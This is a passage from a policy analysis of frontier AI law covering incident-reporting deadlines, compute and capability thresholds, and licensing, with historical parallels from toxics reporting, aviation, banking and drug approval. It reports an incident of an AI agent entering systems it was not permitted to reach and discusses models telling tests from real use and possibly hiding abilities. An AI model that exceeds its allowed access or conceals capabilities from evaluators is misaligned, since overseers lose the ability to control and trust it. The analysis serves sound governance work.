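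| Start of the 15 days | Deadline | Days before the actual report |
|---|---|---|
| The event, 18 June | 3 July | 69 |
| 25 June, if a careful firm would have found it within a week | 10 July | 62 |
| 21 July, if disclosing the Hugging Face breach should have prompted a search | 5 August | 36 |
| Discovery on 1 August, the earliest possible date | 16 August | 25 |
| Discovery on 31 August, the latest possible date | 15 September | None |

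A reporting deadline that runs from the event is the earliest option, but OpenAI could not have met it because it did not yet know what had happened. Such a rule in effect fines companies for poor monitoring. That may be worth doing, but it would also fine some companies over incidents that no reasonable system would have caught.

A deadline that runs from discovery is fairer and much weaker. If OpenAI found the intrusion on or after 26 August, it would have met a 15-day deadline even though its report reached Canberra twelve weeks after the event. For a company that never searches its logs, the deadline never starts to run. A 72-hour rule would have brought OpenAI's report forward by at least a week, and by up to 37 days, but it would not have shortened the weeks before anyone at the company noticed the intrusion.

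The "should have known" dates in the table are guesses, and a regulator would have to argue for them by showing what monitoring a competent developer runs and what it would have found in the logs. The FRONTIER Act does not go as far as a "should have known" standard. Its 72-hour deadline starts when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A company that had those facts could not delay reporting by declining to draw the conclusion, but one that had never gathered them would have no duty to report. A legislature could close much of that gap by combining a short deadline that starts at discovery with a separate duty to keep and review records of what agents do.

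These deadlines apply only if the event meets the definition of a reportable incident. The Medicare intrusion probably would not have counted in California, since it apparently injured nobody. Under the FRONTIER Act, the answer would have depended on whether an agent that goes where it should not is out of its developer's "control", a word the bill does not define. Any report under the Act would have gone to the US federal government. Neither law's incident rules require a developer to tell the owner of the system its model entered, although the owner is usually best placed to limit the damage.

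### Whether a foothold grows

Supporters of starting small hope that a modest reporting duty will lead to stronger powers. The Toxics Release Inventory is their best example. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American manufacturers had to report how much of some 300 chemicals they released each year, and the Environmental Protection Agency had to publish the figures, but the law did not require manufacturers to reduce their releases.

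The numbers embarrassed companies anyway. Monsanto promised in 1988 to cut its toxic air emissions by 90%. The first national figures showed that manufacturers had put about 2.7 billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air in 1987, and supporters of tougher air pollution law cited these figures in Congress. In 1990 Congress told the agency to set emission standards for 189 pollutants. The agency had managed to regulate only seven in the previous two decades. During the 1990s the agency nearly doubled the inventory's list of chemicals and extended reporting to mines and power plants. When the agency relaxed some of the reporting rules in 2006, Congress reversed the change within three years.

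The self-reported figures had political effects, but they were not fully reliable. Reported releases fell by almost half in roughly a decade, but companies estimated their own emissions, and some of the fall came from changes in how they made the estimates. Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the reports with air monitor readings and found that large reported cuts in lead and nitric acid did not appear in the readings. The inventory also provided data to an agency that already had inspectors and the power to fine polluters, while a federal AI office would have to start without either.

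Aviation suggests a different lesson, that people report mistakes more readily to a body that cannot punish them. In December 1974 a TWA flight descended too early while approaching Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration set up a programme for reporting near misses in 1975, but pilots distrusted it because the same agency could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. It removes names from them, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Pilots, controllers and others have since sent in about two million reports.

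This record is good evidence that people report near misses when they are protected from punishment. It is little evidence about whether reporting powers help a regulator gain wider authority, because the federal government had been licensing pilots and aircraft since the 1920s. Regulators who already had strong powers added a confidential channel so that people would talk to them. An AI law could similarly send near-miss reports to a body that cannot fine anyone, while keeping penalties for concealing serious incidents.

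AI law has grown quickly from a limited start. California's 2025 statute gave developers 15 days to report incidents and required no audits. New York set a 72-hour deadline, Illinois added audits, and the FRONTIER Act would add judgments of whether a developer's precautions are adequate. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the House draft on which that bill is based appeared within weeks of the Illinois bill's passage.

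But the incidents of 2026 may explain more of this growth than the reporting laws do. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought new provisions in the bill after the Hugging Face breach. Lieu and Moran had responded to the same disclosure within two days. The disclosure led legislators to act, which supports the basic theory, but there is no evidence yet that a statute can reliably produce such information when a company would prefer silence.

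### Disclosure in place of control

The main objection to starting with information and incident-reporting powers is that legislatures may go no further. Once a law requires developers to publish their safety plans, politicians can claim to have regulated AI, and developers can point to their compliance when someone proposes restrictions. Companies that expect some law to pass have good reason to support one that doesn't constrain their decisions.

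Some of the record fits this worry. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor vetoed it. SB 53, which became law a year later, has neither provision. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with a similar ban on releasing dangerous models, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text closer to California's law. The federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Hashim and colleagues call even the revised version the least prescriptive of three serious bills in Congress, with no binding federal safety standards.

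It is hard to know whether disclosure displaced stronger rules in those states or was the most that could pass. In California the veto came first, which favours the second explanation. New York is more troubling because its legislature had already voted for a ban but ended up with disclosure.

The three recent bills in Congress would all give the government some power to block dangerous models, rather than starting with information and incident-reporting powers alone. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presents incident reporting as one part of a package with civil penalties and emergency authority. Passing the powers together avoids a second vote but gives opponents more to attack. Most of that bill's measures would also take 18 months to come into effect.

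A narrower safeguard is for the statute to specify what officials must do when they receive alarming information. Moran's bill would make the Commerce Department notify congressional leaders of the most serious incidents within 48 hours. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verification organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model. If the same warning came from the developer, the Act's reporting provisions would require the Under Secretary only to review it.

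## Setting the thresholds that switch powers on

A warning about a dangerous model does little good if officials need a new law before they can act on it. A legislature can avoid this by granting regulators a power early and leaving it dormant until a model or company meets a trigger. The restriction then takes effect automatically, and a developer that wants to escape it has to persuade the legislature to repeal it, instead of needing only enough allies to block a new bill.

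American banking law already uses such thresholds. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators kept failing lenders open, hoping they would recover, which made the eventual losses larger. In 1991 Congress responded by requiring regulators to impose stricter limits on a bank as its capital ratios fall. Once tangible equity drops to 2% of assets, the regulator normally has 90 days to put the bank into receivership. These triggers did less well in the 2008 crisis. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found in 2011 that capital tended to fall only after a bank was in trouble. An AI trigger could fail in the same way if it measures something that lags behind the danger.

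### Counting training compute

Training compute is the most common trigger for AI laws, largely because a developer can estimate it before training starts. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, accepts that regulating dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but developers often discover these only after training a model, or even after releasing it. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so a threshold of 10^26 would first apply to models trained with about five times as much compute.

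Nobody has shown that models become dangerous at 10^26 training operations, or at any other number. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) notes that most supporters of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, defended its 10^26 threshold as a rough way to catch the next generation of models. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini almost certainly fell below that threshold, yet outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Reasoning models also do better when they use more computing time on each answer, which a count of training compute doesn't include.

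How to count a model's training compute is open to dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should include compute used to generate artificial training data or lost on a failed run, and how to treat a model that continues to learn after release. A developer close to the threshold will prefer whichever answer keeps it below, and two states with the same threshold could count the same model differently. The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House bill, settles one of these disputes by adding the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original total.

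Its definition does not mention distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's output and gets much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the compute. New York's legislature tried to close that gap in the bill it passed in 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million.

Regulators also have to rely on the compute figures developers report. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical means of checking them.

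### How fast a compute threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering models it would once have covered. If efficiency improves threefold a year, performance that took 10^26 operations of training takes 10^26 ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25, two years later. A 10^26 rule would not cover a model trained with that amount. The EU's 10^25 rule would, but about five weeks later developers could reach the same performance with less than 10^25 operations.

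The threefold rate is uncertain. Epoch AI, an AI research group, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The table applies that range to a model that initially took 10^26 operations to train.

| Halving time | Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after two years | Time until it needs only 10^25 |
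|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 3.0 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.2 years |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.4 years |

Even at the slowest rate, the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls well below 10^26 operations within two years. The estimate describes general performance, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability could fall faster or more slowly.

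Meanwhile, developers use more compute each year, so the same threshold covers more models. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, a developer that trains at 10^25 today will reach 10^26 in about 1.4 years. Ansari puts the past rate at one doubling every six months, or fourfold a year, which would take about 1.7 years. He also gives total growth of 350 million times over 13 years, which is roughly 4.5-fold a year and would take 1.5 years. The past rate is therefore fairly well known, but future growth depends on money, chips and electricity. If growth slowed to twofold a year, the developer would need 3.3 years.

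These trends call for opposite corrections. Suppose the largest models used exactly 10^26 operations when a law passed, and the threefold and fivefold annual rates continued. Two years later, a threshold meant to cover only the largest models would have to be 25 times higher, while one meant to catch every model with the abilities that first worried lawmakers would have to be nine times lower. The two thresholds would be 225 times apart, so a legislature has to decide what its threshold is for. If it fears a known ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall over time, because that ability remains dangerous when better models appear. If it mainly fears unfamiliar abilities in the newest models, the threshold should rise, as Belfield says governments intended for 10^26.

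### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A capability trigger applies when a model demonstrates a particular ability, such as finding and exploiting unknown security flaws without human help. It stays useful longer than a compute trigger because it measures something close to the danger. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) suggests that governments may eventually need a capability trigger as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

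The main difficulty is that developers often run the tests themselves and stand to lose from a bad result. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that capability triggers would discourage developers from investigating or disclosing dangerous properties. A company could test a model for a few hours with poor prompts and truthfully report that it had found nothing.

Models can also often distinguish tests from ordinary use. In 2025 Needham and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. A regulator therefore can't rule out that models hide their abilities when they detect a test, though the study doesn't show that they do. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and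 cut pollution only while the test ran. Researchers exposed the scheme by measuring emissions on the road.

A legislature can reduce these problems by using compute to decide which models need testing, having someone other than the developer run the tests, and letting the results determine whether stronger powers apply. Anthropic has offered Congress a draft bill along these lines. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, and the Commerce Department could then ask a judge to halt the model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Unlike a compute threshold, this trigger can't become outdated, but the government would have to prove its case in court before the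 harm occurred.

### Revenue, spending and designation

Revenue and spending are easier to check than compute use because companies already keep audited accounts. Dollar thresholds also go out of date slowly. At 3% inflation, a fixed threshold takes about 23 years to lose half its value, and Anthropic would adjust its proposed revenue threshold for inflation.

However, a developer's revenue has little to do with whether its models are dangerous. *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*, a commentary on the bill, mentions Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory worth about $32 billion whose website has roughly 320 words. Under the FRONTIER Act, a "large frontier developer" must have both $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A laboratory that spent $3 billion but sold nothing would escape the heavier duties. Anthropic's framework would cover that laboratory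 if its models used enough compute, because either high revenue or high spending is enough. The FRONTIER Act counts affiliates together to prevent companies from avoiding the revenue threshold by dividing their revenue among subsidiaries.

Revenue has one advantage for a legislature worried about indispensable developers, since it roughly indicates how much customers rely on a company. Bommasani and colleagues mention the number of users as another possible measure. A trigger could even be based directly on dependence, such as the share of hospitals that use a developer's models, but it would have to apply while that share was still small.

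Under designation, a regulator decides case by case which models or companies to cover. The European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 operations, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel, if it judges the model as capable as those above the threshold. Developers therefore can't easily escape coverage by staying just under the threshold, but they can challenge a designation in court. After the 2008 crisis, Congress let a council of American financial regulators designate companies other than banks for strict supervision, and the council chose AIG, GE Capital, Prudential and MetLife. MetLife persuaded a court to overturn its designation in 2016. The council released GE Capital after the company had shrunk enough to justify it, then released AIG and Prudential as well, leaving no designated companies by October 2018.

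Designation is therefore a weak trigger if officials become afraid to restrict an indispensable developer, because they can decline to designate it. A numerical trigger doesn't make them use their powers either, but it removes their choice about whether the company is covered.

### Thresholds in force and proposed

The Future of Privacy Forum compared the three American state laws and found that they define a frontier model in much the same way. The table lists the main thresholds.

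| Law or proposal | Training compute | Other test | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | More than 10^25 | Commission can designate models below the threshold | Commission, in either direction |
| California SB 53, in force | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million in annual revenue for the heavier duties | Legislature, with yearly recommendations from officials |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million in annual revenue | Legislature |
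| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 bill | More than 10^26 | Large: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion. All over 36 months | Commerce Department, upward only |
| Anthropic framework, June 2026 | More than 10^25 | Over $500 million in annual AI revenue or over $1 billion in annual AI research spending | An agency would review the criteria yearly |
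| Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025 | None | More than $1 billion in AI research spending in a year | Lawmakers |

The FRONTIER Act's revenue threshold for large developers is much lower than the states'. It is $50 million over three years, which averages less than $17 million a year, about one thirtieth of California's figure. The Act relies mainly on its spending test to exclude small companies.

The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 is already politically disputed. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it listed the compute threshold among the parts to build on, but its own framework sets the threshold ten times lower, at 10^25. In October the venture capitalist David Sacks objected that the company's draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The framework also requires high revenue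 or high research spending, and if the bill keeps that test, most startups would stay outside it however much compute they used. His objection would be reasonable if the bill used compute alone, since frontier developers passed 10^25 years ago and smaller companies are following.

### Who can move a threshold

If only the legislature can change a threshold, every update needs the kind of vote that the trigger was meant to make unnecessary. An agency can act faster, but companies can lobby it with less public attention. An automatic index needs neither a vote nor an agency decision. Every year since 2005, the Federal Trade Commission has adjusted the dollar thresholds that determine which American mergers companies must report in advance. The thresholds rise and fall with national output, and the adjustments cause little controversy. No comparable index exists for compute. Ansari notes that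 the EU's law provides for updates but gives no formula, and anyone writing a formula based on efficiency would have to choose a rate from a range as wide as 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year.

Brundage and colleagues define frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the best, which suggests another kind of self-adjusting measure. As a legal trigger, this definition would follow the frontier without amendment. It would also stop covering each model after about a year, whatever that model could do.

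The direction in which an agency can move a threshold matters as much as how quickly it can move it. The FRONTIER Act would allow only increases to its compute threshold, which loosen the law because fewer models exceed it. The Under Secretary would have to consider at least every two years whether an increase was warranted. The Under Secretary would also have to take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the threshold, but would have no power to lower it. If a dangerous model appeared at 3 × 10^25 operations, the agency would have to ask Congress for a new law.

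A clause that allowed the threshold only to be tightened would have the opposite effect. The agency could lower the threshold as training became cheaper, but anyone who wanted to raise it would have to win a public vote. This would help protect the law from being quietly weakened, which worries supporters of entrenchment. But as compute grew, the law would cover more and more companies, including harmless ones that the agency could not exempt, and these would become natural allies in a campaign for repeal.

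An agency that can move the threshold both ways can correct one set too high or too low, but a weak or captured agency could raise it until the law covered almost nobody. Legislatures can also narrow a law's coverage this way. In 2018, Congress loosened the rules for mid-sized banks by raising the threshold for automatic stricter supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. One compromise would be to let the agency lower an AI threshold by ordinary rule, but raise it only after outside evaluators had found the newly exempt models safe.

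### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these problems by regulating companies. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. They expect such a threshold to need fewer updates, since the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do and legislators can follow that list without technical expertise. A company also can't avoid regulation by declining to test its models.

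They also argue that many dangers come from how a company behaves. It might guard a valuable algorithm badly, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or run dozens of small models together, each below any compute threshold. They compare this with medicine and finance. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug normally stays the same after it leaves the factory. But a financial product can become risky overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the bank, so regulators supervise the whole bank.

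A spending threshold would leave out small developers. If training efficiency tripled each year, the compute for a $1 billion training run would cost about $37 million three years later, even if chips became no cheaper. A company far below the threshold could then reproduce the abilities that had justified the law. Large developers would probably have reached those abilities first, so the regulator would have some warning, but it would have no power under the law over the smaller companies that followed.

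The definition of covered research is also loose. It depends partly on whether a developer aims at reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", and a company might describe its aims more modestly. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a legislature could instead use a model's compute as the trigger and apply the resulting duties to the whole company. The American laws and bills already mix the two approaches, using compute to define frontier developers and money to determine which of them have the heavier duties.

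### Signs that a trigger is failing

A regulator could watch for these signs:

- Models below the threshold match models above it on tests of dangerous abilities. This can happen quickly: OpenAI's small o3-mini equalled the full-sized o1 at mathematics and coding within months.
- Developers' reported compute or spending clusters just below the threshold.
- Developers' own tests never find a dangerous ability, while outside testers find several.
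- Serious incidents mostly involve models or companies that the law doesn't cover.
- The law covers so many harmless models that staff have little time for the most capable ones.
- The agency skips its scheduled reviews, or every review ends in a higher threshold.

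## Licensing before training or release

A licensing requirement is the strongest power that a trigger can activate. Because the model is prohibited until the regulator approves it, the developer has to supply the evidence that it is safe, and the regulator can block it by doing nothing.

A regulator can refuse to approve a new model more easily than it can order an old one off the market, because hospitals that use the old model can keep it after a refusal. The power to refuse a licence should therefore stay credible longer than the power to order a shutdown, though it gives the regulator no control over models already released.

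*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines "approval regulation" as a system in which a regulator requires a company to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may proceed. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the testing rules and the veto strengthen each other, since a company follows the rules closely when it needs approval. Drug companies earn more from new products than from old ones, so even a very profitable company wants to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next drug. AI developers are probably in the same position, because they compete mainly on their newest models.

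A drawback of this default is that officials have more reason to be slow than to be quick. The public notices when a regulator approves something harmful, but the people whom a delayed product would have helped usually never find out.

American law would also make refusing a licence easier to defend than revoking one. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) finds that the First Amendment may give a model's algorithms or outputs some protection, but not enough to rule out licensing. Due process would require the government to define clearly when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. If that interest begins with approval, a regulator could refuse a licence fairly freely but would need a much more careful procedure to revoke one.

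### Where the gate could stand

In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) divides the making of a frontier model into three stages (assembling the hardware, training and deployment) and proposes requirements for each. Microsoft might need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI might need one licence to train a model there and another to sell access to it. Alternatively, a single deployment licence could include conditions on how the developer trained the model. Internal use falls between training and release, and the incidents of 2026 are a good reason to treat it separately.

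| Gate | What the applicant would have to show | What could go wrong if the first gate came later |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Secure buildings and hardware | A foreign government steals a model from a badly protected site |
| Training | Controls on who can reach the model, checks on staff, and a plan for testing during the run | A dangerous model exists before anyone outside has examined the precautions |
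| Internal use | Test results for hacking and loss of control, and monitoring of the model's agents | An unreleased model breaks into another company's systems |
| Release | Independent test results, fixes for the problems found, and monitoring of customers' use | The public gets access to a dangerous model |

A regulator has less evidence when it licenses training than when it licenses release. An applicant for a training licence can describe its security and report how smaller models behaved, but it can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. The regulator therefore judges mostly the company at that stage, and can judge the model itself only when deciding whether to license its release.

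Requiring a license only before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which involved an unreleased model. But for developers that publish their model weights, release is the most important point at which to require one. Anyone can copy the weights once they are public, so a regulator that later revokes the license cannot recall the copies.

### From court orders to bans

Not every proposal to block dangerous models is a licence. In the table, the proposals run roughly from mild to strict.

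| Proposal | What happens if no official acts | Who can change that |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | The model stays in use | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | The model stays in use | The government, in an emergency |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | The model stays in use | The Homeland Security Department, after an incident |
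| Amodei's waiting period, November 2026 | The developer waits 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one | Nobody has to, since the wait ends by itself |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | The developer has no licence | An independent oversight body |
| Jayapal's charters, October 2026 | The company may not operate | Congress, or a new authority for smaller companies |
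| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Advanced development stops, and superintelligence stays illegal | Congress, by passing another law |

Anthropic's draft bill is almost the opposite of a licence, because the government would have to prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court to suspend a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The bill would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, so a health regulator that found a different danger could not stop the model under any law.

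Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act while they were still seeking advice on its text. Jacobs's office describes "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. This sounds easier to use than Anthropic's version, but much will depend on who decides that a danger is immediate and on what evidence. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that an emergency power also depends on a tested shutdown procedure.

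The AI Kill Switch Act would address that problem by requiring companies to remain able to shut down their systems. According to Broadband Breakfast, it would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order would be fined up to $20 million a day. Anthropic's October revenue run-rate was about $222 million a day, so the maximum fine would be about 9% of its revenue. A developer that expected to win in court might keep the model running and pay the fine.

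In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) goes far beyond his company's draft bill. His proposal would let the government block the training and internal use of models as well as their release, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). In that commentary, which is hostile to Amodei, Hot Air suspects him of seeking rules his own allies would administer.

His waiting period would limit how quickly models can help build their successors. Even if training took no time, a 60-day wait would allow at most six generations of models a year to build on one another, and a 90-day wait would allow four. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which would allow 26. No developer produces frontier models nearly that fast, so for now the voluntary wait restricts very little, though it does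 give staff two weeks to examine a new model before it helps build the next one. Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, thinks even the longer waits are too short.

Licensing in the full sense had more support from developers in 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", as quoted in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. That July, Anderljung and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. It proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and a way to enforce compliance, which could be licensing. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley released a framework under which an independent body would license sophisticated general-purpose models.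 Licence-holders would have to manage risks, test before deployment and report incidents.

Three years later, the only bill Anthropic has offered Congress calls for a court order instead. This fits the theory that companies become less willing to accept control as they grow, but it is weak evidence, because Altman risked nothing by making his request when no bill was close to passing, and Amodei's latest essay goes further than Anthropic's bill.

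Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed licensing AI companies themselves. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains that a company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its charter and renew it every ten years. High-risk systems would also have to pass tests in isolated government facilities and win federal approval before release. Jayapal has published a framework but not yet a bill, and the framework doesn't define "AI company".

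Congress would have to decide whether to renew the license of a company that may by then be indispensable. It faced a similar decision with the Second Bank of the United States, which it chartered for twenty years in 1816. The bank was the country's largest and held the government's own money, and both chambers voted to renew its charter. President Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal in 1832, and the charter ran out in 1836. Because the charter would expire unless renewed, one president could end it. The same arrangement would let a president threaten an AI company for reasons unrelated to safety.

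The strictest proposal is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, so no developer could get permission by producing better evidence. It would also pause advanced development until Congress passed comprehensive regulation. The pause would change who benefits from deadlock, because developers would need Congress to pass a law before they could resume, and would have to bargain for the votes.

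### A release gate already in operation

China has required something close to a licence since August 2023. A company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This is formally a filing, but companies wait for the regulator to accept it before they launch. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

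A technical standard from February 2024 describes the tests. A company assembles a bank of questions that its model should refuse to answer, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of them. It can refuse no more than 5% of a second set of acceptable questions, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything.

China's experience is good evidence that a government can require approval before AI models are released without stopping the industry. But the tests concentrate on what models tell the public, especially about politics. Officials can recognize a politically unacceptable answer by reading it, which is easier than judging whether a model would deceive its developer or help someone make a weapon. The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so they don't require approval before training or internal use.

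### How American drug approval grew

Drug regulation, the usual model for AI licensing, did not require licences at first. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned adulterated drugs and false labels, and made manufacturers disclose certain dangerous ingredients, including alcohol and opium. As Carpenter and Ezell note, the government could inspect and remove drugs only after they were on sale. Vaccines were an exception, as they had needed a form of approval before sale since 1902.

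In 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, without testing it for toxicity. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the stock only because the word "elixir" on the label falsely implied that the product contained alcohol.

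Congress had been considering a new drug law since 1933 and passed it in 1938. The law required manufacturers to send the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But if the agency raised no objection within 60 days, the application took effect automatically. The law therefore created a notification system with a veto, and the FDA had to act to keep a drug off the market.

Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, showed how much work this default required. In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Kelsey thought the safety data were poor and kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the review period. She was still blocking it in late 1961, when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but relatively few in the United States, where the company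 had distributed it only for supposed trials.

The 1962 amendments ended automatic approval and required companies to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug worked, even though thalidomide's problem had been safety. Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years investigating drug companies over prices and weak remedies, and the thalidomide scandal won votes for a bill he had already largely written. Congress also applied the new standard to drugs approved since 1938. The FDA had a panel of scientists review more than 3,000 of them, and about 1,000 lacked evidence that they worked.

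This record shows that legislators can strengthen weak premarket controls, and even extend them to products already on sale. But the process took 56 years and two disasters. Carpenter and Ezell point out that statistics and pharmacology also had to advance first, because a law requiring controlled trials would have achieved little in 1906.

### Why the gate survived, and where Congress narrowed it

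Drug companies complained about the cost of approval, but they also benefited from the requirement. Doctors and insurers trusted approved drugs, and a company that had paid for trials had little wish to compete with one that hadn't. A drug awaiting approval did not yet have millions of satisfied users who would write to Congress about losing it.

In the early 1990s the FDA tried to restrict health claims for dietary supplements and treated some ingredients as additives that needed its approval. Manufacturers and health-food shops told customers that the government would take away their vitamins, and Congress received a great many letters. The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 classed supplements as food and exempted them from premarket approval. Makers only had to notify the FDA 75 days before selling most new ingredients, and the agency had to prove that a product was unsafe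 before it could remove it. By the time the FDA banned ephedra, a weight-loss stimulant, in 2004, it had received reports linking the stimulant to more than 100 deaths.

The contrast supports establishing an approval requirement before people depend on the products it covers. It also shows that scope matters, because supplement makers escaped such a requirement by getting Congress to define their product as something else. An AI developer could try the same by describing a new model as a research tool or an update to an old one.

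Other changes kept the approval requirement but made it easier to meet. When Congress extended approval to medical devices in 1976, it let a company avoid the full process by showing that a new device was "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and this became the main route to market. In 1992, after campaigns by people with AIDS, the FDA created a faster path for drugs against serious diseases. It relies on early measures such as tumour size, which may not predict whether patients live longer. In 2018, Congress let some dying patients try drugs that had passed only the first stage of human trials. In each case, people who wanted access made a strong argument against delay, and AI users who urgently need a better model could do the same.

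### Does the comparison hold?

Unlike a drug, a model can change after approval. A developer can train it further, and a customer can alter what it does by connecting it to other software. Carpenter and Ezell ask which changes should count as a new product. If every change does, the regulator will get far too many applications, but if few do, a company could get a cautious version approved and then alter it. Someone can also steal and run a failed model, whereas a failed drug on a shelf is harmless.

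A drug trial works because researchers usually know what harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can count them. If none of 3,000 patients taking a drug develops liver failure, researchers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000, which is three divided by the number of patients. By the same rule, ruling out a failure that occurs once in a million uses would take about three million tests without a failure. An AI developer could run that many, since software tests cost little. But the calculation holds only if the tests resemble ordinary use and the testers recognise the failure when it happens. Neither condition is safe to assume, because models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use and the worst outcomes have never occurred.

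Developers test a model partly by red teaming, in which people try to make it misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that regulators run on banks. Regulators also ran such tests before 2008, but they never assumed a steep enough fall in house prices.

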